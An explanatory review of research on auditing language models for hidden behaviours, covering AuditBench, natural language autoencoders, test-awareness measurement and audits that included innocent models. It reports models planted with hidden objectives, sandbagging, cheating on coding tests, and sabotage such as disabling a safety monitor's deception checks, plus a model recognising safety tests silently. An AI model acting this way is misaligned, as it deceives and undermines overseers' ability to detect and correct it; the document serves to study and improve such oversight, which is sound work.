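| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
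| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same three techniques didn't help when the agent used them itself, but they worked better than any others when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The agent seems to have tried too few different prompts on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used the tool.

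User sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, can reveal a hidden trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then made the same claim and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

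Tools that read the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders did little on average but clearly helped with one model that opposed AI regulation. Chat alone exposed this opposition in one of 16 runs, and a list of active features about governance and regulation raised this to eight. Two of the tools with a helper exposed it in 15 runs.

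### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

The researchers also examined each tool's output without the agent, to see whether it contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing answers tailored to the tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the format of programming-contest problems, and the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. For a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the behaviour correctly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

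Tools can also mislead the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted its budget investigating them. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that people shown coherent groups of errors still drew wrong conclusions from them, so a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to what its user will conclude.

The success rates also do not show how often the agent raises false alarms, because nine wrong guesses do not count against it if the tenth is right. The researchers measured how strongly unmodified Llama displays each behaviour, but they report no run in which the agent audited that unmodified model.

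### Turning activations into text and back

The interpretability tools in AuditBench gave the agent long, noisy lists. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the subject model:

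1. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a concept. In place of the numbers that would normally represent one token of the prompt, the researchers insert the activation itself. The verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

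Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction *ĥ* is close to the original activation *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer still. Both therefore work to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

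If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and reconstructing from the text gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so two copies of one model could develop a private code that nobody else understands. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary prose summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

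A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than those about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading, and nobody has a comparable way to check claims about what the model was "thinking".

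Interventions give some support for those claims. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation in the system prompt, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour did not recur in the public version of the model.

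### What the NLA added to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLA on the 2025 game's model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited flaws in reward models.

Earlier successes at this game had depended on access to the training data, where an investigator could find the invented Oxford study. Agents with an NLA sometimes won without that access. Typically, the agent prompted the model to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some descriptions described the quirk as a known bias of reward models. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not help agents with or without access to the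 data.

The NLA did not help agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. These agents already did well without it. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. It mainly helped them connect the quirks to their common cause, which may be the harder part.

The test was also somewhat favourable to the NLA. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of this model, and the researchers trained the NLA on that layer. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's activations, after finding that the old rules undervalued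 it. They report no audit of an ordinary Haiku 3.5, so the false-alarm rate is unknown here too.

### Tests that Claude recognised without saying so

The best-known NLA finding comes from a model with no planted behaviour. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning showed no sign of suspicion, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

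A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. To measure how common this recognition was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grader found awareness of testing in the description of any of those tokens. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

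For comparison, the researchers applied the same measure to 50 real coding sessions and flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Researchers rarely measure false alarms on an unmodified model, although this test covered one suspicion chosen beforehand rather than an open search. The estimate is also rough, since two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate of 1% or 10%. Because one positive description is enough to flag a transcript, an error rate of one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. An evaluation in which barely more than 5% of transcripts are flagged is therefore weak evidence.

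The pattern across conditions is more convincing. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing its situation as a test, fell when they steered it the other way, and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests. These changes are in the expected direction, but the percentages can't be read as probabilities. On the blackmail test, the model wrote openly about being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness, because 50 tokens from a long response can easily miss the relevant passage.

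### An agent that clusters before it tests

The agents described so far choose what to look at. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines an agent with the kind of clustering that SpRAy introduced. The system searches for sparse autoencoder features that matter for a given topic, then works out what each one responds to.

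The search half starts with a set of prompts and records how active every feature is on each prompt. It compresses these records, links each prompt to its nearest neighbours, and divides the graph into groups of closely connected prompts. For every group, it tests which features are more active inside the group than outside it, correcting for the large number of tests. A language model screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

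In the second half, the agent tries to explain one feature. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if its hypothesis is right and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the activations, and revises the hypothesis. One feature had the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but after revision the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French in discussions of technical problems.

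Marin-Llobet and Ferrando scored the first explanation of each feature and its revisions on seven measures. A revised explanation came top for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The French example shows that revision can help, but these rates don't establish that it usually does, because the agent could revise each explanation up to four times. If the original and four revisions were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come top 80% of the time.

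The statistical tests in the searching half need similar caution. When the groups of prompts come from clustering the features' activity, testing the same activity for differences between groups makes some features look more significant than they are, just as people divided into two groups by height will always differ in height. Testing on fresh prompts would avoid this. The researchers did check the surviving features on prompts from known categories, including five language families, programming, mathematics and harmful requests, and the features were more active there than on random prompts.

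Those checks involve categories that someone had already named. They show that clusters of activations can lead an agent to relevant features in unmodified models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They don't measure how often the agent would discover a flaw nobody had thought of, or how often it would report a flaw that isn't real.

### Audits that included innocent models

Two studies measured false accusations and reached opposite results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's checks for deception.

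An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from roughly 700 starting instructions. The human auditor then had two hours to judge the models. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models. Random guessing would classify all five correctly only 3% of the time, so the method clearly works on saboteurs this blatant. But two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

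The agent did much worse without the human. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always described the incriminating transcripts for the other two correctly one by one, but they did not stand out among thousands of others when it summarised the whole collection. The human found those two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

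*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the models' makers tried to mislead the auditors. Two of the five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The other three had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI spent 160 hours examining the models. They wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the real sandbaggers, so they classified only one model correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

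The auditors were humans facing an opponent, so the result doesn't give a false-alarm rate for agents. But it shows that a high discovery rate means little on its own, because every ordinary language model has harmless oddities, and an auditor who expects to find something can take these as evidence of a planted behaviour.

### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

The AuditBench team acknowledge that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. They planted each behaviour through short, narrow training, which earlier research found changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that emerges gradually throughout training might be spread more widely across the activations.

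Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than those that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might have to work out when and how, and its written reasoning could reveal this. But such a model might also adapt to the auditors' attempts to expose it. The forum post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* adds that direct training may leave unusually strong traces in the activations, which would help tools that read activations.

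The available evidence suggests that the way a behaviour is planted strongly affects how well auditing works. Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations with the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Most tools were worse than plain chat on these harder models, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar when they rebuilt the model with the hidden objective. Asking the original model to continue a third-person text about the assistant had revealed relevant information in 11.4% of samples, but the same method almost never worked on the replica.

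AuditBench addresses this variation by testing every tool on models built in many ways, since nobody knows which of them future models will resemble. This guards against tools that exploit one training recipe, but it can't show that any of the recipes resembles how unplanted behaviours arise in real training.

Auditing tools have also helped to find flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's broad-searching agent found that Claude models tend to drift into blissful spiritual talk in long conversations. NLA descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it, as though the model had inferred that the user wasn't a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated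 the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These successes show that the tools work on natural flaws, but they can't be used to calculate what fraction of such flaws the tools find.

AuditBench contained an accidental flaw. The researchers later had a language model search 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for odd behaviour that had not been planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. Nearly all these cases came from models with the stronger training against confession, and were caused by an error in the data for that training. The researchers corrected the error, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

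The check also flagged other odd behaviours, but these almost never recurred when the researchers sampled about 17,000 further answers, so they were either very rare or not real. By contrast, the flaw revealed by a search across all the transcripts appeared in more than 2,000 separate investigations.

### How much of a model's behaviour an agent sees

An agent's investigation can be long and still cover very little. In the hidden-objective game, one winning run that Anthropic published in outline lasted at least 780 turns. The AuditBench agent's 25,000 tokens would allow about 100 messages if each message and the reasoning behind it used 250 tokens. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would have only a 10% chance of including a case, and a sample of 2,100 would have an 88% chance. If the rate is one in 100,000, even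 2,100 conversations would have only a 2% chance of including a case, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce ten.

Agents choose their prompts deliberately, which helps when they have a good idea of where to look. Treutlein and colleagues' agent provoked blatant sabotage from models that committed it in fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks. But targeting likely problems makes the prompts less like normal use. Anthropic measures how realistic a test is by showing a language model pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from real use, and counting how often it mistakes the test for the real one. An agent using unrealistic prompts may miss what the audited model does in response to ordinary ones, especially if that model recognises the test.

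One remedy would be to cluster a large collection of real conversations first, then send the agent to investigate the strangest groups. None of these studies did so. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system comes closest, but it clusters a set of prompts assembled for a particular question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that agents could cluster NLA descriptions across many activations. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, and they consider it impractical to describe every token of even one transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

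The Petri summaries in AuditBench come closest to testing the idea. They covered the 50 most suspicious of roughly 318 conversations, ranked but not grouped. The agent did slightly worse with the summaries than without them. It asked the subject model about a third as many questions, and in half of the runs it used those questions to pursue Petri's themes, such as self-preservation, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. The effect varied by behaviour. With the summaries, the agent's successes rose from 17 runs in 64 to 41 for excessive deference to users, but fell from 60 to 37 for a concern for animal welfare. Petri's starting instructions mostly concerned sabotage, so clusters of real conversations might mislead an agent less, but the agent would still need a reason to look beyond them.
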